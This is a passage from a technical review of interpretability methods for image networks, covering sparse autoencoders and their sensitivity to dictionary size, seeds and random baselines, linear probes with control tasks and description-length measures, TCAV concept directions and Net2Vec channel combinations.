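Klindt and colleagues tested one part of this account, the claim that features add up. They gave a vision transformer one picture of an elephant, one of a pink ball and one of both. The sum of the first two representations was close to the third. Photographs of a real dog and cat gave a similar result. Over ten further examples, the match was clearly better than a baseline in the network's representation (p < 10⁻⁵) but not in the raw pixels (p ≈ 0.88). This is good evidence that features combine linearly, but it doesn't show that there are more features than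 units, because features would also add up in a layer with one unit per feature.

A layer can also have polysemantic units without superposition. Unit 1 in the rotation example responds to both dogs and wheels, although the layer has as many units as features. Polysemanticity is a property of one unit, while superposition is a property of the whole layer. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. A rotation can separate features that are only mixed, but separating superposed features takes more axes than the layer has units.

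### Learning new axes

Dictionary learning learns such axes from the activations themselves. It approximates each activation vector as a weighted sum of learned directions, called atoms, which together form the dictionary. The weights are called the vector's code. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) show that several older methods solve this same problem under different restrictions.

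| Method | Restriction | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | Each vector uses exactly one atom | Sorts activations into clusters |
| Principal component analysis | Atoms are at right angles | Cannot have more atoms than channels |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation | Codes and atoms are never negative | Atoms add up and never cancel, but activations must be non-negative too |
| Sparse autoencoder | Few codes are non-zero, and a small network computes them | Can have many more atoms than channels |

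A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has two parts. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a code z by computing weighted sums and setting most of them to zero. Its decoder multiplies each entry of z by the corresponding atom and adds up the results, giving a reconstruction x̂. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard loss as

L = average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

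The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a constant λ times the sum of the code's entries, which are all non-negative. λ sets how strongly training favours sparse codes.

An SAE with atoms for the dog, the wheel and the lamp can reconstruct the activation (1, 1) exactly with either a lamp of strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ, or a dog and a wheel of strength 1 each, for a total penalty of 2λ. The lamp therefore gives the lower loss. This is the right answer if lamps are common and dogs seldom stand in front of wheels, but the wrong one if the photograph shows a dog and a wheel. Sparse coding can recover superposed features only when few of them are active at once, and the loss has no term for whether people can understand the atoms. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about SAEs for vision.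 A dictionary may be large, sparse and nearly orthogonal even if its atoms match nothing that people recognise.

Low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee the right atoms either. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, one popular type of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 features. Another type, TopK, which keeps only the *k* largest entries of the code, recovered 99.9% of the features. But when some features were much rarer than others, which is probably more realistic, TopK recovered 43% and the other three types recovered between 7% and 9%, mainly the most common features.

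### The dictionary as a source of differences

Training the network determines its channels, but dictionary features also depend on choices made afterward, such as the dictionary's size. For a ResNet-18, *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a dictionary of 16,384 atoms, with at most 16 active at a time. The network's last convolutional layer has 512 channels, so the dictionary is 32 times as large. In the earlier model of 100 equally common concepts, 512 units would detect 64 concepts and 16,384 units would detect all 100, even if each unit's chance of a match stayed the same. The number of unique detectors is therefore a poor way to compare a dictionary with the channels it came from.

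Dictionary size and sparsity also affect scores for single features. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) scores each feature on whether it responds to one kind of thing. With the same underlying network, larger dictionaries contained more features with high scores, and changing the sparsity setting also changed the scores.

Even the weighting of the SAE's reconstruction loss can change the score. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* gave more weight to reconstructing the ResNet-18 dimensions that already scored well on semantic consistency, which measures whether a unit responds to one kind of content. The resulting SAE features scored higher on semantic consistency. This gain is partly to be expected, because the same measure was used to set the weights, but it shows that a score can rise without any change in the network.

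The type of SAE limits which concepts it can find. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) reports that SAEs with the common ReLU encoder work best when a flat boundary can separate each concept from the rest. TopK SAEs assume that concepts differ in angle and that each needs the same number of dimensions. For instance, a TopK SAE with *k* = 16 allows 16 atoms for a blank wall, the same number as for a crowded street. In experiments ranging from toy data to real activations, SAEs missed concepts that did not fit their assumptions. If retraining changed the geometry of a network's concepts, measured interpretability might therefore rise with one type of SAE and fall with another.

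### Different seeds, different features

The axes an SAE finds also depend on chance, because training starts from random weights and a different random seed can lead to a different dictionary for the same network. Fel and colleagues measured this by pairing the atoms of two dictionaries one to one so that the average cosine similarity of the pairs (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) was as high as possible. For TopK SAEs trained on DINOv2, a vision transformer, the average was only about 0.5. Older dictionary methods were more stable but reconstructed the activations less accurately.

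Fel and colleagues interpret an average of 0.5, as a first approximation, to mean that half the concepts survive and half are new. The average alone can't establish this, since it would also be 0.5 if every atom had moved by 60 degrees. Studies also differ on what counts as a match. In one example, Fel and colleagues treat an important feature for "rabbit" as having no counterpart in another run, where its nearest equivalent has a similarity of 0.58. In their 2026 study of vision transformers, Colin and colleagues call a feature stable if its best match exceeds 0.5, so the rabbit feature would count as stable.

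In language models, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) finds that features without a counterpart in another run are often quite interpretable, which suggests that each run recovers only some of the interpretable features. Seed effects are a serious problem for claims about a particular feature, but perhaps a smaller one for claims about a layer's average score. When Colin and colleagues trained a second SAE for each model and kept only the stable features, the models' median scores for how well people could locate a feature changed by at most 0.033.

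Fel and colleagues proposed a remedy, the archetypal SAE, which requires every atom to be a weighted average of data points. Its dictionaries were much more similar across runs. But Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, traced this stability to the initial atoms. The archetypal runs all started with the same atoms, obtained by k-means clustering, so the distance between their dictionaries was zero before training, whereas the ordinary SAEs started with different random atoms.

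Brzozowski and Chung then trained both kinds of SAE from random starting points on Pythia-160m, a small language model. After 50 million tokens (pieces of text), the average distance from an atom to its nearest equivalent in the other run was about 0.35 for archetypal SAEs and 0.17 for ordinary ones. Archetypal SAEs might not do worse in vision, but the shared starting point is still a flaw in the original vision comparison. When runs begin with the same dictionary, their agreement is weak evidence that training produced it.

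Brzozowski and Chung also found a problem with cosine similarity. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a similarity of 0.98, but after their mean, (10, 0), is subtracted, they point in opposite directions and have a similarity of −1. On DINOv2, the average similarity among the k-means starting points was 0.298 before the mean was subtracted and −0.001 after. The original paper describes a preprocessing step that would remove this bias, but they found no such step in the public code.

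### Baselines with nothing learned

A high score for dictionary features would mean little if random weights also produced it. Researchers can randomise either the network or the dictionary, and the two tests measure different things.

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of them with random weights. A separate language model described each feature and then used that description to predict where the feature was active. In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones, though the gap was wider in the smaller models. As a control, the researchers replaced each word's input vector with fresh noise every time the word occurred, and the scores fell nearly to chance.

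The features still differed in kind. Those from random networks tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens and did not become more complex in later layers, whereas those from trained networks did. A feature that fires on a single word is easy to describe, which is probably why the scores were similar for trained and random networks. This result is a reason not to use the average score as evidence of learning, but it does not show that trained networks contain nothing more than random ones. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work on chess games in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones.

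Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised the dictionary. One baseline froze the decoder's atoms at their random starting values, and another froze the encoder at its own. A third, "soft-frozen" baseline let the atoms move as long as their cosine similarity to the starting direction remained at least 0.8. The figures below are for one type of SAE on a middle layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B. Probing accuracy measures how well a single feature identifies a concept, and guessing would give 0.50. The editing score measures how well changing features alters one fact about a subject without altering others.

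| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen atoms | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen random atoms | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, because no single baseline does so on every measure. Their main comparison uses the probing score from the frozen atoms and the editing score from the soft-frozen ones. Across three layers in two language models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

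The soft-frozen atoms aren't fully random either, since a similarity of 0.8 lets training determine up to 36% of an atom's squared length. But tightening the limit to 0.95, which cuts that share to about 10%, lowered probing accuracy only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. This supports the weaker conclusion that much of a good score on these tests can come from having tens of thousands of directions to choose from, even if training has barely shaped them.

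All of these scores come from language models. For vision, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with untrained ones on four layers of CLIP ViT-B/32, a transformer trained on images and captions, but they only looked at the images that activated the features. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 were clearer than the untrained ones, while many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. This comparison is too informal to show how large the difference is, and it does not include an untrained vision network. The language results may not apply to vision, because text is made of words that are easy to name, while images are made of pixels. The rotated AlexNet provides a scored baseline for a convolutional network, but it tests the alignment of the channels, not how a learned dictionary would score on random weights.

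## Reading concepts from a whole layer with linear probes

Rotating a layer's axes hides concepts from anyone who inspects one channel at a time, but a classifier that uses all the channels together can still detect them. To train a linear probe, a researcher freezes the network, runs labelled images through it and stores one layer's activations. The researcher then turns each image's activations into a single vector, either by averaging each channel's map to one number (pooling) or by keeping every value of every map (flattening). The researcher fits a linear classifier to these vectors, measures its accuracy on held-out images, and repeats the process for the other layers.

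The method's standard reference for image classifiers is Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. Their probe turns a layer's vector h into class probabilities by

softmax(Wh + b),

where W holds one row of weights per class, b holds one constant per class, and softmax rescales the scores so that they are positive and sum to one. Training minimises the cross-entropy, the average of −log(probability given to the correct class). This problem is convex, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Nothing the probe learns flows back into the network.

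### Error falls with depth

Alain and Bengio probed a trained ResNet-50 after each of its 16 blocks, using pooled activations to predict which of the 1,000 ImageNet classes each image belonged to. Random guessing would be wrong 99.9% of the time.

| Where the probe reads | Channels | Error at the first block | Error at the last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 3 | 0.99 | – |
| Blocks 1–3 | 256 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
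| Blocks 4–7 | 512 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Blocks 8–13 | 1,024 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Blocks 14–16 | 2,048 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

Of the total fall of 0.68 in the probe's error, 0.53 takes place between blocks with the same number of channels, so a bigger probe is not the main reason for the fall. The probe does get more inputs in later layers. After pooling, the pixels presumably give it only the average red, green and blue of the photograph, while the last block gives it 2,048 numbers. But the three steps at which the number of channels doubles account for only 0.10 of the fall, nearly all of it at the last one.

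The error fell almost as steadily in Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier. Some of its layers have hundreds of thousands of values, so Alain and Bengio gave each probe only 1,000 of them, chosen at random. They acknowledge that this favours small layers, since 1,000 values are a quarter of a layer with 4,000 but about 0.2% of one with 426,320. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) probed a ResNet-152 for 300 classes and found that accuracy peaked only at the end of the network.

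All of these probes predicted categories that the network was trained to predict. At the last pooled layer, such a probe has the same form as the network's final classifier and should do about as well. Probe accuracy at earlier layers shows how far the classification has progressed. If retraining makes a network more accurate, probe accuracy at the late layers will rise too, even if no unit or direction has become easier to understand.

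A probe for "striped" or "wheel" tests something different, because the network never received those labels. Alain and Bengio describe this use as testing whether a given part of the model contains information about some factor. Such probes are more relevant to interpretability, but they share Network Dissection's vocabulary problem. *Probing Classifiers* points out that the researcher has to choose the property in advance and needs annotated data for it.

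### Information and how easily a probe can extract it

The falling error may look as if the network were adding information about the classes, which is impossible. A layer's activations h depend only on the image x, so for any label y

I(y; h) ≤ I(y; x),

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. This is the data processing inequality. Each layer has at most as much information as the one before it, and the pixels have the most of all. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion and the same file printed as hexadecimal digits. The digits contain at least as much information, but only the photograph would warn a person in time.

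A layer can make a concept readable by a linear probe without adding information. For example, suppose one channel detects wheels, another detects dogs, and the probe must predict whether exactly one of the two is present. The next layer adds a channel that computes max(0, wheel + dog − 1).

| What is there | Wheel | Dog | Added channel | Exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
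| Wheel | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Dog | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |

No straight line in the plane of the first two channels separates the "yes" cases from the "no" cases. If the four cases are equally common, a linear probe minimises its loss by outputting 50% every time. With the added channel, wheel + dog − 2 × added is 1 in the "yes" cases and 0 in the others, so a linear probe makes no errors. The added channel is a function of the other two, so it adds no information.

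The usable information changed. It depends on the family of classifiers used to read the layer, and it equals the lowest average loss the family can reach without the layer as input, minus the lowest it can reach with it. In the example, it rises from 0 bits to 1 bit for linear probes. For a family that includes every possible function, it stays at 1 bit, the same as the mutual information.

Researchers disagree about which family of probes to use. *Probing Classifiers* reports one group's argument that the most complex probe available gives the best estimate of a model's information about a property. That is correct for mutual information, but it would make the measure useless for comparing layers, because the pixels would always rank first. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability methods, recommend the simplest probe that works.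 A complex probe may compute the property itself, so its success may only show that the property can be computed from the layer. They also warn that low accuracy does not prove that a layer fails to encode a concept. In the example, the linear probe fails completely even though the layer contains the answer.

### Why a probe cannot tell whether units match concepts

Suppose retraining changes a layer's activations from h to Ah, where A is any invertible matrix, and leaves everything else alone. For every probe (W, b) on the old layer, the probe (WA⁻¹, b) on the new one gives

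WA⁻¹(Ah) + b = Wh + b,

which is the same output for every image. The two layers therefore allow exactly the same set of predictions, and the lowest reachable loss is identical. This also holds for pooled activations if A acts on the channels at each position, because the average of the transformed vectors is the transformed average. Adding hidden layers to the probe makes no difference, since its first layer of weights can absorb A⁻¹ in the same way.

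The random rotation of AlexNet's last layer was one such matrix, so it would not have changed the accuracy of an unregularised linear probe for any concept. Higher probe accuracy is therefore not evidence that any single channel has come to match a concept.

Regularisation partly removes this invariance. Most researchers penalise large weights to keep the probe from overfitting, usually by adding a penalty on the sum of their squares and sometimes on the sum of their absolute values. The table gives the weights needed to read "dog" from a layer with a wheel channel and a dog channel, and from two transformed versions of that layer.

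| Version of the layer | Weights that read "dog" | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel per concept | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 1.41 |
| All activations halved | (0, 2) | 4 | 2 |

Rotating a layer's activations doesn't change the squared penalty, but the absolute penalty is lower when the concept has its own channel, so a probe trained with the absolute penalty is sensitive to concept alignment as well as readability. Both penalties depend on the scale of the activations. If retraining only shrinks a layer's activations, a probe with a fixed penalty may lose accuracy even though the concept is still as easy to separate. Tuning the penalty strength for each network on separate validation images removes the effect of a uniform change of scale.

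### Other things that move the score

The number of weights in a layer's probe depends on how the researcher turned the layer's feature maps into vectors. In ResNet-50, block 4 has 512 channels with 28 × 28 positions, and block 16 has 2,048 channels with 7 × 7. The probe on block 16 has four times as many inputs as the one on block 4 after pooling, but a quarter as many after flattening (100,352 against 401,408). Doubling the height and width of the input image would roughly quadruple both flattened figures and leave the pooled ones unchanged. However, pooling discards where things are and dilutes the signal from a small object that activates only a few positions.

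The number of inputs matters because a linear classifier with *d* inputs can usually fit any yes-or-no labelling of up to *d* + 1 images perfectly. A probe on 2,048 channels could therefore fit 2,000 training photographs perfectly even if their labels had nothing to do with the pictures. Testing on held-out images reveals this overfitting, but does not remove the advantage that a wider layer may have when there is plenty of data. If probe accuracy improves after a network is widened, the layers should also be compared at equal size, for example by using the same number of randomly chosen or projected features from each.

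Correlated concepts are harder to detect, because they raise accuracy on held-out images as well. For example, half the photographs in a probing dataset might contain a wheel, with a car visible in 90% of those and in 10% of the rest. A layer that encodes cars perfectly and wheels not at all would let a probe for "wheel" reach 90% accuracy. The same probe would always be wrong on bicycles and on cars with hidden wheels. If a retrained network gets better at recognising cars, its score for "wheel" will rise too. Detecting this requires images that break the correlation, and the average score over a whole dataset can hide the probe's errors on them.

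### The same probe on an untrained network

A probe accuracy of 88% means little without a comparison. One option is to train the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random weights and report

gain from training = accuracy on the trained network − accuracy on the untrained network.

A probe's error can fall with depth even in an untrained network, so falling error is not in itself a sign of learning. Alain and Bengio probed a small convolutional network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, before any training. The probe's error fell from 8% at the input to 2% deeper in the network, with the largest improvement at the first step that sets negative values to zero. Not every untrained network shows this pattern. *Deep Learning for BioImaging* (2026) tested untrained vision transformers on biological images and obtained nearly the same score at every depth, 0.20 at the start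 and 0.19 at the final layer. That score measured retrieval rather than probe accuracy, but the contrast suggests that an untrained baseline has to use the same architecture and layer as the trained network.

In *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) applied probes to several image classifiers, including AlexNet and ResNet-18, throughout training. They deliberately trained many of the networks on partly wrong labels. For each class, their main probe finds the directions that explain 99% of the variance in that class's activations. It then assigns a new image to the class whose directions span the subspace at the smallest angle to the image's activations. Before training, the probes classified images significantly better than chance from the networks' layers, while the networks' own outputs were roughly at chance level.

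In ResNet-18, probe accuracy on the earliest layer stayed largely flat throughout training. With heavily corrupted labels, probes on some early layers of the untrained network beat the best accuracy the network itself reached during training. Ketha and Ramaswamy suggest that the size of these layers, 16,384 values each, may be the reason. This is plausible, and a comparison at equal size could test it.

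The choice of probe also affected their results. The angle-based probe is quadratic, so they designed a linear one for comparison. The linear probe did better in some networks, especially when many labels were wrong, while the quadratic one had clearly higher accuracy on the best layers of ResNet-18. A ranking of layers or networks may therefore depend on the probe, and a study that reports only one kind of probe can't show whether its ranking would hold with another.

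Raw pixels are an even simpler baseline. *Conditional Predictive Sufficient Statistics for Visual Representation Learning* (2026) probed each block of an image model trained without labels.

| Dataset | Start of the network | Best block | Output | Linear classifier on pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 15.0% | 87.3% (block 2) | 77.2% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 20.0% | 32.2% (block 3) | 28.2% | 32.1% |

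Accuracy peaked in the middle of the network and then fell, whereas in the ImageNet classifiers it rose steadily. This fits the view that the steady rise comes from training for the probed classes. On MNIST, no block's probe was as accurate as the pixel classifier. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the network, since the probe read only the vector at the last position while the pixel classifier had the whole image. Still, the rise from 15.0% to 87.3% would, on its own, make the representation seem better than it is.

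However, even an untrained network's representation has structure. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) measured how far the dimensions of one network's representation recur in other networks. Untrained versions of 79 architectures scored 0.223 among themselves, slightly above the 0.196 of the trained models. Architecture alone evidently creates a good deal of shared structure. Subtracting the untrained score isolates the effect of training, but the structure behind that score may still be real and readable.

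### Control tasks and selectivity

The baseline with random weights changes the network and keeps the labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, did the reverse. They worked with ELMo, a language model that gives each word a vector depending on its sentence, and trained probes to predict parts of speech such as "noun" or "adjective" from 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag. If "cat" drew "adverb", it was an adverb wherever it occurred. The model cannot have learned these tags, so a probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. They define

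selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate, but the large non-linear one can memorise arbitrary tags nearly as well as it learns the real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%. Shrinking the probe's hidden layer, strengthening the penalty on weights or using fewer training examples could raise selectivity. Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs and hidden units during training, did not reliably raise it.

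Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. With linear probes, ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that the probe uses that identity as a shortcut. An untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors had nearly the same accuracy as the second layer (96.3%) but much lower selectivity (20.6).

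Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found that which probe is best can depend on which of the two kinds of control is used. They tested a linear probe, a probe with hidden layers and a prompting method on the language model GPT-2. The prompting method trains a series of vectors that are placed before the sentence and lead the model to give the answer itself.

| Probe | Trained GPT-2 | Random weights | Control task on trained GPT-2 | Selectivity | Control task on random weights |
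|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28% | 13.14% | 74.48% | 19.80 | 7.66% |
| Hidden layers | 94.01% | 47.89% | 69.58% | 24.43 | 45.71% |
| Linear | 89.56% | 38.84% | 48.75% | 40.81 | 35.76% |

Prompting learns almost nothing from the random network, where always guessing the most common tag would score 12.58%. By that standard it is the best of the three probes, but it has the lowest selectivity. Li and colleagues attribute this contradiction to the assumption in control tasks that accuracy on random labels depends only on the probe's capacity. All three probes did worse on the control task when the network had random weights, so the representation must also help with memorising.

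The objection is sound, and it matters most when researchers compare two networks. If retraining makes individual inputs easier to tell apart but leaves the concept as readable as before, control accuracy rises and selectivity falls. Reporting both accuracies along with their difference shows readers which accuracy changed.

### What a control task for images would need

Hewitt and Liang's design works because words repeat, so a probe can memorise the tag of "cat" in training and use it when "cat" appears again in the test. If every photograph got its own random label, no probe could do better than chance on new photographs, because none of them would have appeared in training. Selectivity would then be accuracy minus chance. *Probing Classifiers* notes that it is unclear how to apply the idea beyond properties of single words.

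An image version of the control task would need groups that appear in both the training and test sets, and ImageNet's classes could serve. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 classes are dog breeds and the real task is to predict "dog". For the control task, a researcher would draw 100 classes at random, label every photograph from them "yes", and test the probe on new photographs from the same 1,000 classes. "Yes" would be as common as "dog" is in the real task, and the probe could succeed only by recognising classes and memorising which ones were drawn.

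Late layers would probably do well on this control, because training has already made the classes easy to separate there. A high score for "dog" at the last layer might then mostly reflect the network's ability to separate breeds. Assigning random labels by class wouldn't suit a concept that varies within a class, such as whether a car's wheels are visible. It might work better to use several photographs of each object and give them all the same random label.

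Some controls carry over more easily. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) trains probes to reconstruct a network's input from a layer, and also trains them on shuffled targets to measure how much a decoder can fit when the data has no structure. It starts with an exactly solved linear decoder and adds capacity step by step, which separates what a linear decoder recovers from what a larger decoder adds. *Probing Classifiers* describes another control, in which researchers train the original model on data where the probed property never varies. For images, they could train a classifier without striped objects and then probe it for stripes. In the language experiments, probes could learn such a property even though it was useless for the model's task.

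### Counting the bits a probe needs

Accuracy measures how well a trained probe predicts labels, but not how much data or how many weights it needed. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure both at once. They imagine a sender who knows the labels and a receiver who has only the activations, and count the bits needed to transmit the labels. Without a probe, each label takes log₂ *K* bits if there are *K* equally likely classes. With a probe that gives the correct label probability *p*, it takes −log₂ *p* bits, but the receiver must also obtain the probe.

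The online code avoids sending the probe. The sender transmits a first block of t₁ labels at full cost, both sides train the same probe on it, and the sender uses that probe to encode the next block. Both then retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block | probe trained on all earlier blocks).

This example uses 16 photographs labelled "striped" or "not striped", and two layers whose probes differ only in how quickly they learn. Each number in brackets is an invented probability for the correct label, assumed to be the same for every photograph in the block.

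| Photographs | Layer A | Layer B | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| 3–4 | 1 bit (0.71) | 2 bits (0.50) | 2 bits (0.50) |
| 5–8 | 1 bit (0.84) | 2 bits (0.71) | 4 bits (0.50) |
| 9–16 | 1 bit (0.92) | 1 bit (0.92) | 8 bits (0.50) |
| Total | 5 bits | 7 bits | 16 bits |

The probes for layers A and B perform equally well on the last eight photographs. The code for A is shorter because its probe needed fewer examples to reach that performance.

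Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo, using the control tasks of Hewitt and Liang. At the layer of plain word vectors, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but transmitting the random tags took 302 kilobits, compared with 173 for the real ones. In a separate comparison on parts of speech, accuracy was only 2.1 percentage points higher with a trained first layer than with a random one, but the random layer's code was 53% longer. Code length was also more stable than accuracy across random seeds and probe settings.

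Description length does not solve the problem of axes. An invertible linear change of the layer does not alter which predictions an unregularised probe can make, so the best code based on those predictions also stays the same. The same paper's variational code can change, because it includes the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and favours probes with few of them. It should therefore be shorter when few channels encode a concept, so it mixes readability with alignment, as the absolute penalty does.

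Most of the evidence for these controls comes from language models, but the online code requires only a probe and growing subsets of labelled images, not repeated words. It may also be safer for vision than the variational code. Voita and Titov found that both codes gave similar results on text, but they cite earlier experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in which the variational code compressed the labels much less than the online code did.

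## Concept directions and whether the classifier uses them

The weights of a linear probe define a direction in a layer's activation space. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, used such directions to test whether the classifier's output depends on the concept, which probe accuracy does not measure. They call the direction a concept activation vector (CAV) and the test TCAV ("testing with CAVs").

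### From example images to a score

To get a vector for "striped", a researcher collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, and runs both through the network. The researcher then trains a linear classifier on one layer's activations to tell the two sets apart. The CAV is the vector perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary, scaled to length 1 and pointing towards the striped side. "Striped" doesn't have to be one of the network's training labels. For some concepts, Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures from a search engine.

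Let f(x) be the layer's activations for image x, h the function by which the rest of the network turns them into the score for one class (before softmax), and v the CAV. The class's sensitivity to the concept at that image is the directional derivative

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v.

The gradient ∇h gives the rate at which the class score changes with each activation, so S(x) is the rate at which the score changes when the activations move slightly along v. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S(x) is positive.

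Here is an invented layer with two channels, a "striped" vector of (0.6, 0.8) and three photographs of zebras.

| Photograph | Gradient of the zebra score | S(x) | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra from the side | (2, 1) | 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 | Yes |
| Zebra's head | (1, −0.5) | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | Yes |
| Distant herd | (−1, −1) | −0.6 − 0.8 = −1.4 | No |

The TCAV score is 2/3. The head counts as much as the side view, although its sensitivity is a tenth as large. A small change in the head's gradient would halve the score. The gradients differ between photographs because the later layers are non-linear. If only linear operations separate a layer from the class scores, the gradient is the same for every image, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1.

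Rotating the layer's axes rotates the gradient and the vector together, so S(x) does not change. TCAV, like a linear probe, therefore cannot detect whether concepts match single channels. Rescaling a channel, however, can change the TCAV score. Suppose retraining doubles channel 1 and the next layer halves its weights on that channel, which leaves every prediction unchanged. The first entry of each gradient halves, and so does the first weight of an unregularised classifier. The three sensitivities become 1.1, −0.25 and −0.95, up to a common factor, and the TCAV score falls from 0.67 to 0.33.

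### The test against random images

Any two sets of images produce a vector, even two random sets. The sign of a vector from random sets is arbitrary, so TCAV scores from many such vectors should average about 0.5, but a single score can easily be 0 or 1. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain each CAV, typically 500 times, against different random images. They apply a two-sided t-test to the scores and keep the concept only if the mean differs significantly from 0.5. In GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, this test removed a high score of "dotted" for zebras at one layer. "Striped" was the most important of the tested textures wherever the vectors passed the test.

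The test detects consistent effects, even small ones. If the scores from 500 runs have a standard deviation of 0.1, their mean has a standard error of 0.0045. A mean of 0.52 would then pass the test easily, even though the concept lowers the class score for nearly half the images.

Better evidence for TCAV comes from an experiment in which the right answer was roughly known. Kim and colleagues trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then removed the captions and measured accuracy, which stays high only if a network relies on the picture. For cabs, all four networks relied on the picture and had high TCAV scores for it. For cucumbers, both accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the picture rose as the captions became less reliable. When 50 people judged from heatmaps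 whether the picture or the caption mattered more, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The experiment covers few classes, and picture and caption are easier to separate than "striped" and "dotted", but few interpretability measures have passed a comparable check.

### One channel or a combination

A CAV may put weight on every channel, whereas Network Dissection considers one channel at a time. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) compared the two approaches on the same task. It kept Network Dissection's threshold, which makes each channel active at 0.5% of positions, and learned one weight per channel for each concept. The weighted combination marks the concept wherever the weights of the active channels add up to more than zero. For example, a "dog" combination might give weight 1 to a channel for dogs' heads and −1.5 to a channel for cats' faces. Where both are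 active, the sum is −0.5, so the combination does not mark a dog.

For each of 682 Broden concepts with pixel labels, Fong and Vedaldi used training images to choose the best single channel and to learn the combination of channels. They then compared the IoUs of the two on held-out images. They also compared how well the single channel and the combination could classify whether an image contains a concept, using averaged activation maps and 1,189 concepts. The table gives the share of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the single channel in AlexNet.

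| Layer | Marking the concept's pixels | Classifying whole images |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| conv2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| conv3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| conv4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| conv5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

A single channel is a combination in which all other weights are zero, so with enough data the combination should almost never do worse than the best single channel. Fong and Vedaldi found that the combinations that did worse had few training images or involved objects covering less than 1% of the picture, which are hard to learn at the low resolution of deep layers. In classification, 103 of the 133 concepts for which the combination did worse at conv5 had at most 20 positive training images. The falling figures for segmentation therefore need not mean that deeper layers have more dedicated channels.

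Most concepts needed far fewer than the 256 channels of conv5. When Fong and Vedaldi retrained the classifiers on only the channels with the largest weights, accuracy levelled off at about 50 channels for most categories and about 15 for scenes. Segmentation was best with 8 channels for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours.

Individual channels also matched several concepts. In the segmentation task, about 15% of conv1's channels were each the best single-channel match for at least 20 concepts. One conv5 channel responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, which a person might find understandable even though it spans three labels.

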